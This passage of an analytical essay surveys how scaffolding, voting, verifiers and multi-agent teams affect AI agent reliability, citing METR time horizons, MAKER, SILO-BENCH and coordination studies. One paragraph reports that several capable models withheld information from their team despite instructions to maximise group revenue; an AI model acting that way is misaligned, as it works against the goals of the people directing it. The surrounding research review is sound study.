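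Token savings are easier to believe than near-perfect scores. On the public games, *PRO-LONG* came within two to four points of the strongest earlier harness while using between a sixth and a quarter as many tokens.

### Gains measured in training compute

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to compare gains like these with gains from training. Suppose a model trained with computation $C$ reaches a certain score with an enhancement, and a similar model without it would need training computation $C'$ to reach the same score. The *compute-equivalent gain* is $C'/C$.

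Their example of tool use is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights that could call a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3 on benchmarks of facts, mathematics and dates, although training GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation. On those benchmarks, the gain from tools was therefore equivalent to increasing the model's training computation more than 20 times.

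Most of the enhancements they surveyed had a gain above 5. But "without expensive retraining" leaves room for cheap retraining, and many of the techniques use it. Toolformer's developers fine-tuned it at about 0.1% of the original training cost. The survey's two largest figures, more than 2,000 on mathematics and more than 3,900 on following instructions, also come from methods that change the weights. Three techniques with an estimated gain left the weights alone:

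| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|
| Putting a few solved examples in the prompt | over 26 on one benchmark, less on others | 5 to 50 times higher |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | over 9 on many benchmarks | 10 times higher |
| An agent loop with memory and self-correction | over 10 on a programming benchmark | about 80 times higher |

Fixed models therefore gained a lot, but they cost users more to run. The figures are rough because Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and took their data from other people's papers. A gain of 10 on one benchmark is also worth less than ten times the training, because more training tends to improve a model at everything. The paper leaves open how far the gains add up when developers combine techniques.

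The figures describe models from 2023 and earlier, and they don't transfer to a harness from 2026. Expressing Astra's 37-point gain in the same unit would require ARC-AGI-3 scores for a family of similar models trained with known amounts of computation. The baseline has also changed. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, step-by-step reasoning began as a prompting technique, and OpenAI later built it into its o1 model. Adding such a technique from outside would do little for a model that already has it.

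### Learning on the job

In *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI*, a May 2025 episode of his podcast, Patel interviewed Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, two researchers at Anthropic. Douglas argued that even if progress on algorithms stalled, existing ones could automate white-collar work, given enough of the right data. Companies spend so much on office salaries that collecting the data would easily pay for itself. Bricken thought this would be true even if developers had to feed the model every task by hand. Both expected white-collar work to be automated within five years.

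This is the weak version of the claim. Douglas imagined training on recordings of what people do on their screens at work, followed by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model makes attempts and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Neither man said the models of May 2025 could do the jobs as they were. Douglas raised the strong version as an open question. Products at the time kept notes about a user's wishes as text and put them into the prompt, and he wondered whether a capable model with enough of these notes would suffice or whether developers would have to update the weights for each use.

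The next month, in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel argued that notes are not enough. He had spent over a hundred hours building tools for his show, and he rated the models five out of ten at simple language tasks such as rewriting transcripts and picking clips. His main complaint was that they didn't improve. When he wrote an essay with a model and corrected its first few paragraphs, its suggestions became good, but the improvement disappeared when the session ended.

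He compares the situation to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one longer written instructions, a method that would teach no child to play. He thought that if AI progress stopped, less than 25% of white-collar jobs would disappear, because the systems could do many subtasks but couldn't build up the context that makes an employee useful. He gives no calculation for that figure, and a loss close to it would still be enormous. He gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to learn on the job as easily as a person by 2032.

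In *Why Dwarkesh Is Wrong About AGI*, Miessler calls this a "skill issue" and says the limits exist only for people who aren't fully using the technology. A hundred hours of one man's tinkering is weak evidence, as he says. But if getting a model to edit a podcast takes longer than that, the setup is itself a job that the model isn't doing.

Ryan Greenblatt made a more specific objection in a comment below Patel's essay. He suspected that fine-tuning and a bit of reinforcement learning would solve the podcast tasks, and that in most other work the models failed for different reasons, such as being confused or being bad agents. He saw the gap between reinforcement learning and human learning as one of degree, with models worse than humans at judging their own work and needing more examples to learn the same thing. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both change the weights, so his remedy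 again supports the weak version.

Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, from August 2025, suggested that examples in the context might only jog a model's memory of ideas from its training, without teaching it anything new. It argued that if models could really learn from a few examples, they would be able to solve ARC puzzles, which they now can. The designers of ARC-AGI-3 also tried to avoid any likeness to existing games, but Astra worked out the rules and invented a compact shorthand for them in its notes. Heavy training on similar games could explain part of this, but recalling ideas from training no longer seems an adequate description of what models do.

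The methods that worked on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026 (preserved reasoning, compaction, searchable logs and programs written by the agent) all leave the model's weights fixed. Patel's claim that users are stuck with the abilities a model has out of the box now looks too strong. The answer to Douglas's question is a partial yes, since text and code were enough for a model to learn an unfamiliar game.

Games are a favourable case, however, because their rules don't change, every action gets an immediate response, and an agent can test a theory against its log. Developing a podcast editor's taste offers none of these advantages. The games also require little learning. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, people who solved a game took a median of about eight minutes, whereas Patel's test is how well a video editor understands the show after six months. ARC Prize scores each game separately, so the benchmark doesn't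 show whether experience with one game helps with the next.

In a December 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, which also appears as *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), Dwarkesh Patel predicted gradual progress. He expected AI companies to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning, but thought reaching the human level might take another five to ten years. He also noted that the companies were paying for training environments to teach models to use web browsers and Excel. He argues that this training is pointless if models will soon learn such skills on the job, and that AGI is not close if they won't.

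A third possibility, at least for jobs, is that a company could train its models in the skills most offices share and store the details specific to each office in files. Files have an advantage over an employee's experience, because every copy of the agent can read them as soon as one copy has written them. Such a system could do a lot of work without learning the way a person does, if most of what an employee learns in six months can be written down.

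## Reliability over long chains of steps

An agent with good notes can still ruin a long job with one mistake. The third premise of the argument for teams was that a verifier catches errors. How much that premise matters depends on how fast errors accumulate without a verifier.

### How errors compound

Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right with probability $p$, its errors are independent, and a single error ruins the task. Its chance of completing $n$ steps is then $p^n$. At 99% per step, it completes 100 steps about 37% of the time and 1,000 steps less than once in 20,000 attempts. To complete 1,000 steps 99% of the time, it would need $p = 0.99^{1/1000}$, or about one error in 100,000 steps.

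Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find the number of steps that a model completes with probability $s$:

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time has an even chance of completing 693. On a test of short questions, the second model would score less than one percentage point higher. Scores on such tests can therefore rise slowly while the length of the tasks that models can complete grows quickly.

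The formula assumes that agents never repair their mistakes, which is too pessimistic. Yann LeCun used similar assumptions in a 2023 talk with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". In work like programming, only uncaught errors compound, because a programmer whose change breaks a program usually notices the crash and fixes the mistake.

### Half-lives and time horizons

Most work doesn't come in countable steps. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, instead measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. It gives an agent many tasks of different lengths and fits a curve to the success rates. The agent's 50% *time horizon* is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate.

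Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, suggested in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, where task length is the time a human would need. Its success rate would then fall exponentially with task length, with the 50% horizon $h$ as its half-life. The chance of completing a task of length $t$ would be $2^{-t/h}$, so doubling the length squares the chance of success. The 80% horizon would be $\ln 0.8 / \ln 0.5$, or about 0.32, of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about one-seventieth of it.

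The half-life model worked quite well for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Given the agent's 50% horizon of 59 minutes, it predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and METR measured 15. It did much worse for Claude Opus 4.5. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, METR measured a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. The half-life model then predicts an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, but the measured figure was 27. Opus 4.5 failed at far more short tasks than an agent with a steady half-life of nearly five hours would.

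Ord has since dropped his assumption of a constant failure rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, from February 2026, he accepts a newer analysis of METR's data in which the failure rate falls during a task. The analysis uses the curve $e^{-(t/\lambda)^k}$, where $k = 1$ means a constant rate and a lower $k$ means a falling one. The value of $k$ was about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. A $k$ of 0.6 would still put the 80% horizon of Opus 4.5 at about 44 minutes. Ord says he is puzzled by the gap and suspects noise, since there is little data on any one model.

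A failure rate that fell during a task would make long jobs easier to complete, because an agent that had got through the first hour would be more likely to get through the second. However, a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same curve even if each task's failure rate is constant. If half the tasks have a half-life of 1 hour and the other half 16 hours, the 80% horizon for the whole set is about 22% of the 50% horizon, instead of the 32% that a single constant failure rate would give. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his original paper, and Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that horizon curves of the usual shapes can't rule out even a failure rate that rises during a task.

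Repeated attempts at the same task carry more information. If the failure rate were constant within each task, two attempts would both succeed as often as one attempt at a task twice as long. For the five strongest models in METR's older data, Zhao finds that both attempts succeed more often than that. This could mean that agents become more likely to fail as they go on, or that longer tasks are harder per minute of human time. The evidence is fragile, though. In METR's newer data, the effect is no longer statistically clear for any leading model when Zhao uses only tasks that METR timed people on. (Zhao also reports that AI assistants did much of the mathematics, which the author then checked.)

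People's success rates seem to fall more slowly than agents' as tasks get longer. In METR's data, people succeeded at about half of tasks lasting an hour and a half. If their chance of failing were the same in every minute of work, they would succeed at less than 1% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded at more than 20%. (Ord gives the predicted rate for 12 hours as 6.25%, which is actually the rate for six hours.) People may be better at fixing their earlier mistakes, but a mix of stronger and weaker workers could also explain the pattern.

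Newer models have much longer time horizons than Opus 4.5. In May 2026, METR estimated the 50% time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and said its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. A 50% success rate is too low for most jobs, and the data provide little evidence about horizons at higher rates. Ord points out that two curves that fit the data about equally well give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of 20.

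### The effect of past errors

Sinha and colleagues tested whether the error rate per step stays constant when the steps are equally hard. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number from −99 to 99. Each turn, they named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge. Most models were almost perfect on the first step, but even the best in this test, Qwen3-32B, had gone wrong more than half the time within 15 turns.

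To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors. When the history had no errors, the largest models were still nearly perfect at turn 100. The more errors it contained, the more new ones the models made, and making the models larger did not remove this effect. A plausible explanation is that training teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and a record full of errors is most likely to continue with another error.

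Two other changes helped. Qwen3 models that reason before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their developers had used reinforcement learning to train them to reason, so this remedy supports the weak version of the claim. Deleting old turns from the context, which needs only scaffolding, reduced the problem for models that don't reason. Telling models to check their own answers did not fully solve it.

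Reasoning also let models do far more in one turn. DeepSeek-V3 could not add more than six numbers when it had to answer without reasoning first, while R1, its reasoning version, could add over 100. GPT-5 could add 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy.

### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that relies on scaffolding alone. MAKER solves the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player must move a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least $2^{20} - 1$ moves, or 1,048,575.

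MAKER gives every move to a new agent. The agent receives the rules, the strategy, the previous move and the current position, and returns the next move and the resulting position. It never receives the reasoning of earlier agents, so errors in that reasoning can't carry over. All the agents run on GPT-4.1-mini, a small fixed model that doesn't do extended reasoning.

Software collects answers for each move until one answer has $k$ more votes than any other. It discards answers that run past 750 tokens or break the required format, because these are often signs that the model's reasoning has gone wrong. About 1 in 1,000 short answers was wrong, compared with about 1 in 10 of those over about 700 tokens.

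If an agent is right with probability $p$, and all the wrong votes go to a single rival answer, the right answer wins with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

Raising this to the power $s$ gives the chance of completing $s$ steps without an error. To make that chance at least $t$, the lead must be

$$k_{\min} = \left\lceil \frac{\ln(t^{-1/s} - 1)}{\ln\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)} \right\rceil,$$

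where the brackets mean rounding up. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of $s$. With $p = 0.99$ and a target of 95%, it is 3 for a thousand steps, 4 for a million and 6 for a billion. Without voting, the same agent would almost certainly fail within a thousand steps.

Voting works only if the steps are small. If each agent had to make many moves at once, two agents would seldom both get every move right, and the cost of reaching a decision would grow exponentially with the number of moves. MAKER completed the whole puzzle without an error by deciding one move at a time and accepting a move once it led by 3 votes.

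The result is strong evidence that scaffolding can make a fixed model vastly more reliable, but Meyerson and colleagues gave MAKER much of what a worker would have to figure out. They defined the steps in advance and put the full strategy in the prompt: if the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, move that disk one peg clockwise, and otherwise make the only legal move that doesn't involve it. They also chose the model and the lead by testing sample moves for which they already knew the right answers. They acknowledge that a short conventional program could solve the same puzzle. They were testing whether models can carry out a plan, and they leave coming up with one to future work.

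In a preliminary experiment, agents proposed ways of dividing up a multiplication, voted on the proposals and then solved the parts. With enough votes, the system got every product of two five-digit numbers right and 95% of the products of six-digit numbers, though multiplication is a problem that divides neatly into parts.

In the main experiment, the vote nearly failed at step 10,241, where some agents read the third peg from the wrong end, missed the small disk on top, and tried to put disk 13 there. The right answer needed 18 rounds to win. The two wrong answers gave the same illegal move and differed only in how the result was written, which split the wrong votes. If agents had been more likely to make that mistake than to avoid it, extra votes would have made the wrong answer more likely to win.

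### Voting when errors are shared

If three agents are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability $0.9^3 + 3 \times 0.9^2 \times 0.1$, or 97.2%. Suppose instead that all three fail on the same 5% of cases, while each is still right 90% of the time overall. On the remaining cases, each agent is right 94.7% of the time and, if their errors there are independent, the majority is right 99.2% of the time. The team's overall accuracy is then $0.95 \times 0.992$, or about 94.2%. Adding more agents that fail on those same cases could not raise it above 95%.

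*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) gives the general rule for votes between a right and a wrong answer. As the number of votes grows, the failure rate approaches the share of cases in which a single answer is more likely to be wrong than right. With more than two possible answers, voting can do better, because the right answer can win with less than half the votes if the wrong votes are split among several answers.

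Different models tend to make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. In a second comparison of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even if they came from different companies. Voting may therefore correct fewer errors as models improve.

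Newer tests show how this affects voting. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on judgements about sentences. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) had three models decide how prediction markets should settle.

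| Test | Voters | Best single model | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombian law | 15 | 90.5% | 84.3% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (first set) | 9 | 71.8% | 72.0% |
| The same task (second set) | 9 | 84.2% | 77.7% |
| Which of two explanations is likelier? | 9 | 91.2% | 88.7% |
| Settling prediction markets | 3 | about 82% | 82.9% |

With independent errors, the majority would have scored about 94% in the second row and 91% in the last.

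A standard formula converts correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones. If $N$ voters have an average error correlation of $\rho$, they are worth

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

independent votes. Kohli measured a correlation of 0.39 on the first set of sentences, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 votes, and no number of similar models would be worth more than 2.6. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. Some of these errors may be defensible, however. Kohli counted a model as wrong if it disagreed with the majority of 100 people, and deliberately included sentences on which people were divided.

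Copies of one model can be even more alike. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) reports correlations between 0.53 and 0.97 for repeated answers from the same model. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) reports that giving each copy a different problem-solving strategy did not help on competition mathematics. Repeated attempts also tend to succeed or fail together on METR's longer tasks. Zhao cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian in which a model's attempts at a task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the attempts had been independent.

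MAKER mostly escaped this problem because its steps were so easy. In two trial runs over 10,000 sample moves, GPT-4.1-mini never got the same move wrong twice. Its errors were mostly random slips, which voting removes very efficiently. Voting does little about a misconception that most of the voters hold. (Agents that talk to each other can also spread errors, which makes their votes less independent still.)

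Better ways of choosing among answers have a limit too. A vote or a router can only return an answer that one of the models gave, so it fails whenever they are all wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) estimates how often this happens. All 67 models in the main test were wrong on 5.2% of mathematics problems, so choosing among their answers could get at most 94.8% right. The share that every model got wrong was 7.9% for programming and 12.7% for science questions without multiple-choice options.

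The mathematics figure is based on only 17 problems, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. Software graded the answers, so a problem with a mistake in its answer key would look the same as one that no model can solve. The limit also doesn't apply to teams that combine partial solutions into an answer none of their members gave.

Most teams don't get close to the limit. For 98.4% of the Colombian questions, at least one model was right, but the votes didn't show which one. On an easier mix of questions, Chen found that a perfect selector would have raised accuracy from 92.3% to 96.7%. None of the four automatic routers tested achieved a meaningful share of that gain.

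### What verifiers add

Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one. With a perfect verifier, the right answer has to turn up only once, because the verifier rejects all the others. An agent that is right on just 10% of its attempts would then have a 99% chance of success after 44 independent attempts, whereas a vote among the same attempts could easily pick a common mistake.

Real verifiers let some errors through. Suppose an agent is right 90% of the time, and a verifier accepts every right answer and one in ten of the wrong ones. If the agent tries again after each rejection, the share of accepted answers that are right is

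$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1} \approx 98.9\%.$$

This removes almost nine-tenths of the errors, but a chain of 100 such steps would still succeed only about a third of the time.

The calculation also assumes that the verifier's mistakes are independent of the agent's, which is often false when the verifier is another model. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overstate the accuracy of weaker models. A judge that compares answers with its own will accept a wrong answer whenever it would have made the same mistake.

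Software can check code and formal proofs without relying on a language model to judge them. A test suite runs a program and compares its output with the expected result. A proof checker confirms that every line of a formal proof follows from earlier lines by fixed rules. Both can run after every change, so an agent can fix an error before building on it. Even a very simple check can be effective. At MAKER's hardest step, checking that no disk rested on a smaller one would have ruled out both wrong answers.

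These checks still miss some errors. The same rule would accept a legal move in the wrong direction. Tests cover only the cases someone thought to include, and a proof checker doesn't check whether the theorem matches what its author meant.

Open-ended work has few checks of this kind. A program can't establish whether a market report addresses the right question or gives sound advice. A person can judge these things, but doing so takes time the team was supposed to save, and some mistakes show up only months later, when a decision turns out badly. An early error can therefore affect every later step without being detected.

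METR's time horizons are little help in judging how well models do messy work. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that the tasks in METR's original study had clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR rated the "messiness" of its longer tasks from 0 to 16. They averaged 3.2 and none scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. METR found fairly similar results for its tidier and messier tasks, but none of its tasks were very messy.

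Ord adds that reinforcement learning works best on tasks that a program can score. A good verifier therefore both catches a fixed model's errors and supplies the reward for training its successor. Error correction and training may both progress more slowly on work that lacks a good verifier.

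## What coordination between agents costs

Votes and checks can make each part of a job more reliable, but a team must still put the parts together. The fourth premise of the argument for teams was that a team's gains outweigh the losses from this coordination.

Suppose one agent reads a company's filings for a market report and another writes the summary. The first agent finds that revenue rose 20%, mostly because of one contract that ends next year. It passes on the 20% figure but leaves out the contract, so the second agent predicts more growth. A single agent doing both jobs would still have had the information about the contract in its context.

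When agents split the work, each has only part of the context. Some information loss is hard to avoid when they share it, because the sender has to guess what the receiver will need. The agents can also end up working from different information. If the reading agent later finds a corrected filing, the writing agent will keep using the old figure until it gets another message. Every message also uses tokens that could have gone to the report. These problems can grow faster than the team, since 4 agents form 6 pairs that might need to communicate, 10 form 45, and 50 form 1,225.

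### One agent against four kinds of team

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), at Google and MIT, measured these drawbacks in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They ran nine fixed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, each as a single agent and in four kinds of team. Every arrangement had the same tools, prompts and reasoning budget, which averaged about 4,800 tokens per task. The current version covers six benchmarks and 260 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark.

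In an *independent* team, the agents work in parallel without contact, and the software joins their outputs without comparing them. A *centralised* team has an orchestrator that reviews the workers' results before combining them. In a *decentralised* team, the agents debate in rounds until they agree. A *hybrid* team has an orchestrator and also lets the workers message each other.

This table gives the single agent's average score and the relative change with two of the teams:

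| Benchmark | Single agent | Centralised team | Independent team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | +0.2% | −35% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | −1.2% | −11% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 52.2% | −3.1% | −14.9% |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −50.3% | −70.0% |

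The 80.8% gain was a rise in score from 34.9% to 63.1%. Decentralised teams did best on web research (+9.2%) and office tasks (+5.6%). The average change over all teams and benchmarks was −0.3%. It would be clearly negative without Finance Agent, the only benchmark on which every kind of team beat the single agent.

Judging by the agents' logs, the results seem to differ so much because some tasks are easier to divide than others. In financial analysis, one agent can read the news while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations, and none has to wait for the others. In PlanCraft, a single agent asked to make a diorite wall looked up the recipe, moved six blocks of diorite into the crafting grid and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third. Only the third agent's work was necessary, since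 looking up a recipe takes one step and every agent could already see the inventory.

Communication between agents also leaves fewer tokens for reasoning in each turn. Single agents took 7.2 turns per task on average, and centralised teams took 27.7. A budget of 4,800 reasoning tokens therefore comes to about 670 per turn for a single agent, but only about 170 for a centralised team. In Kim and colleagues' fitted curve, doubling a team's size roughly triples the number of turns. They conclude that beyond three or four agents, each agent has too few tokens left to reason well. But in their preliminary test with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best in teams of seven, so the limit is less strict than they suggest.

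The budgets may not have been equal either. Centralised teams succeeded about as often as single agents on average (46.3% against 46.6%), but the study reports less than a third as many successes per token for the teams. Both figures can be right only if the teams used about three times as many tokens in total, perhaps because their messages were not counted in the reasoning budget. If so, the comparison favoured the teams, and they still did no better on average.

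### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues also report that extra agents start to hurt once a single agent scores above about 45%. The figure comes from a regression in which the effect of adding agents is proportional to

$$0.040 - 0.236P,$$

where $P$ is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations above the average. The effect is zero at $P = 0.17$, which corresponds to a score of about 45%. Below that, the regression predicts that a larger team will do better, and above it, worse. This makes sense, because an agent that already gets most tasks right has less to gain from help, while the cost of coordinating remains.

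The evidence for the 45% threshold is weaker than the researchers suggest when they call it their most robust finding. They derive it from the combined effect of the single agent's score and team size, which does not pass their strictest statistical test. The single agent's score on its own does pass, but that shows only that tasks that are easier for one agent are also easier for teams. The averages don't follow the rule closely either. Terminal-Bench was about as hard for a single agent as Finance Agent, yet centralised teams did much worse on one and much better on the other. The threshold does fit 15 of the 16 pairings of model and benchmark on the two benchmarks that the researchers added later, though they ran only 20 tasks for each. Teams plausibly help less when one agent already does well, but 45% is a rough figure, and whether the task can be divided seems to matter at least as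 much.

The full regression explains only about 37% of the variation in scores on combinations held out of the fitting ($R^2$ = 0.373, down from 0.513 in the first version of the study, which had four benchmarks). A much simpler regression using only the model's general capability, the number of tools and the number of agents has an $R^2$ of 0.360, so the detailed measurements of coordination add very little. The full regression picks the best arrangement 87% of the time on benchmarks used to fit it, but it predicts scores on new benchmarks poorly.

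### What "17 times the errors" means

In a Google blog post also called *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, Kim and Liu (2026) write that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, while teams with an orchestrator amplified them 4.4 times. The single agents failed on 53% of tasks, so no team could fail even twice as often. The first figure therefore can't mean that independent teams gave 17 times as many wrong answers.

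The figures are estimates of how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on the tokens in the agents' logs. Measured by failed tasks instead, independent teams did about 1.2 times as badly as single agents, and centralised teams did about the same as single agents. There is still some evidence for having a central check, because the rate of errors in which an agent left out something already established was 8.3% in centralised teams, compared with 24.1% in independent ones. However, the independent teams did not vote on their answers, so their poor results are little evidence about systems like MAKER, whose agents also worked separately but chose each move by vote.

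### Tasks that one agent could do alone

Some researchers isolate the effect of coordination by taking a problem that one agent can solve and dividing its information among several. *SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this with 30 kinds of programming problem. Each agent receives an equal share of the data and must submit the answer for the whole set. In the easiest problems, such as finding the largest number, the agents only have to combine their results. In harder ones they have to pass information along a chain of neighbours, and the hardest, such as sorting the whole list, may require every agent to get information from every other.

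This table compares one agent holding all the data with a team, both using OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B:

| Team size | Combining results (one agent → team) | Passing along a chain (one agent → team) | Exchanging everything (one agent → team) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.7% → 82.0% | 90.0% → 62.0% | 80.0% → 41.0% |
| 10 | 76.7% → 51.3% | 73.3% → 22.0% | 60.0% → 9.0% |
| 50 | 33.3% → 18.0% | 30.0% → 6.0% | 26.7% → 0% |

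Teams of two lost 15% to 49% of the single agent's success rate, and teams of fifty lost 46% to 100%. The total amount of data grows with the team, so the single agent's scores fall too. By the last row, one agent can no longer do the task reliably, but splitting the data among fifty lowers the success rate further. This is evidence against the idea that using a team is enough to get around the limits of one model's context. However, Liu and colleagues tested only three open models, and the best, DeepSeek-V3.1, did about twice as well overall as GPT-OSS-120B.

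In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the same kind of loss for pairs of agents. They wrote 32 types of puzzle that a single model can usually solve, then gave two copies of the model half the information each and let them talk. The "tax" is the single agent's score minus the pair's. The weakest of the 11 models lost roughly half of their solo performance. The loss shrank steadily as models became more capable, but even the best lost some. It was largest on spatial puzzles, such as finding a path through a grid. Two agents may number the rows from different ends, and one misplaced step ruins the rest of the path.

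Two copies of the small model GPT-4.1-nano scored 0.35 out of 1, and two copies of GPT-5 scored 0.93. One of each scored 0.71 or 0.76, depending on which went first. Both mixed scores were above 0.64, the average for the two same-model pairs. The weak model gained a lot from its partner, but anyone with access to GPT-5 would have done better to use two copies of it.

Sun and colleagues find that stronger models lose less by coordinating, while Kim and colleagues find that teams help less when a single agent already does well. Both can be true, since a stronger model may communicate better and also need less help. Coordination losses could therefore shrink with each new model without making teams any more worthwhile on tasks that fit in one context.

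Capable agents don't always cooperate, though. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, agents had instructions to maximise their group's total revenue, and they lost nothing by sharing information. OpenAI's o3 reached only 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Several of the capable models withheld information although they gained nothing by it. These models are old by now, but the result shows that an agent can do its own part of a job well and still cooperate poorly. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) also reports that two models programming together did worse than one alone.

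### How teams go wrong

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri and colleagues identified 14 ways teams of agents fail and sorted them into three broad groups: failures of specification, misalignment between agents, and failures of verification. Kim and colleagues use the same three groups.

A specification failure is a mistake in setting up the work, such as needlessly dividing a three-step task in PlanCraft. More instructions about roles wouldn't have helped there, because the roles were the problem.

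Misalignment happens when agents hold conflicting views of the task or its state. In one *SILO-BENCH* run, 100 agents had to compute a checksum, a single number derived from all their data. Eighty-six submitted the same value, but the others submitted 11 different values between them. More communication channels can make this worse. Coordination failures made up 1.8% of cases in the centralised teams that Kim and colleagues studied and 12.4% in the hybrid teams, which had both an orchestrator and direct messages.

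Verification fails when nobody makes sure that the answer is complete and correct. Another agent in a team of 100 submitted its answer after hearing from only 28 of them, and gave 208 when the right answer was 114. Of the runs whose logs Liu and colleagues analysed, 37% contained a premature submission like this one. In 30% the agents failed to agree, and in 29% an agent had all the data and still miscalculated. (Some runs had more than one of these problems.)

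The agents were often good at organising how they exchanged information. When they had to find the largest number, they chose the most efficient plan, sending their results to one agent, without being told to. But on the hardest problems, having one agent lead in this way made the results worse, because that agent then had to process everything, which dividing the data was meant to avoid.

Sun and colleagues trace failed conversations to four mistakes. An agent states something that neither half of the information supports, doesn't ask its partner for a missing fact, answers before combining the two halves, or accepts the partner's answer without working it out again. The agents could solve the same puzzles alone, so most of these failures come from how they handle conversation.

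### Coordination as an engineering problem

If conversation is the problem, better instructions might fix some of it. Sun and colleagues added four rules to the prompt, one against each omission, and recovered about 38% of the lost performance without changing any weights. When they left out the rule to work through the partner's answer again, the recovery fell to about 10%. The estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that agents lose a lot of performance by trusting each other too easily. According to Sun and colleagues, *The Collaboration Gap*, an earlier study of agents solving a maze together, found that having a stronger model start the conversation recovered most of the loss, also without changing any weights.

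A more ambitious answer is to get rid of direct messages between agents. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination*, by Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2026), most of them at Meta, describes a system called ScaleMAS that does this and also has no orchestrator or assigned roles. When an agent finishes a piece of work, it publishes the result to a shared store, with references to any earlier entries it used. Other agents search the store when they need something. Each search returns a limited number of short entries, so the amount an agent has to read per search doesn't grow with the team.

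The search ranks entries by relevance and by how often other agents have cited them. Each citation raises an entry's weight from $s$ to $s + \alpha(1 - s)$, where $\alpha$ is a fixed fraction, and the weight decays over time unless agents cite the entry again. An agent can therefore find work that others have relied on without reading every entry. With eight agents, searching by relevance alone scored 40.8% on BrowseComp-Plus, and adding the citation weight raised the score to 60.0%.

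Qi and colleagues first tested the system with Qwen3.5-9B, a small model. Going from one agent to sixteen raised its score from 38.1% to 65.3% on BrowseComp-Plus and from 24% to 56% on formal mathematical proofs. They then tested up to 128 agents on two tasks. The score on proofs levelled off just below 60%, while the score on finding contradictions in software documentation kept rising, from 4.1% with one agent to 50.9% with 128.

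The contradiction test is somewhat biased towards large teams. The researchers designed it to reward combining information, and they don't penalise false alarms, so a team can raise its score by reporting more suspected contradictions. This bias can't fully explain the result, because two other kinds of team never exceeded 7% on the same test, even with 128 agents.

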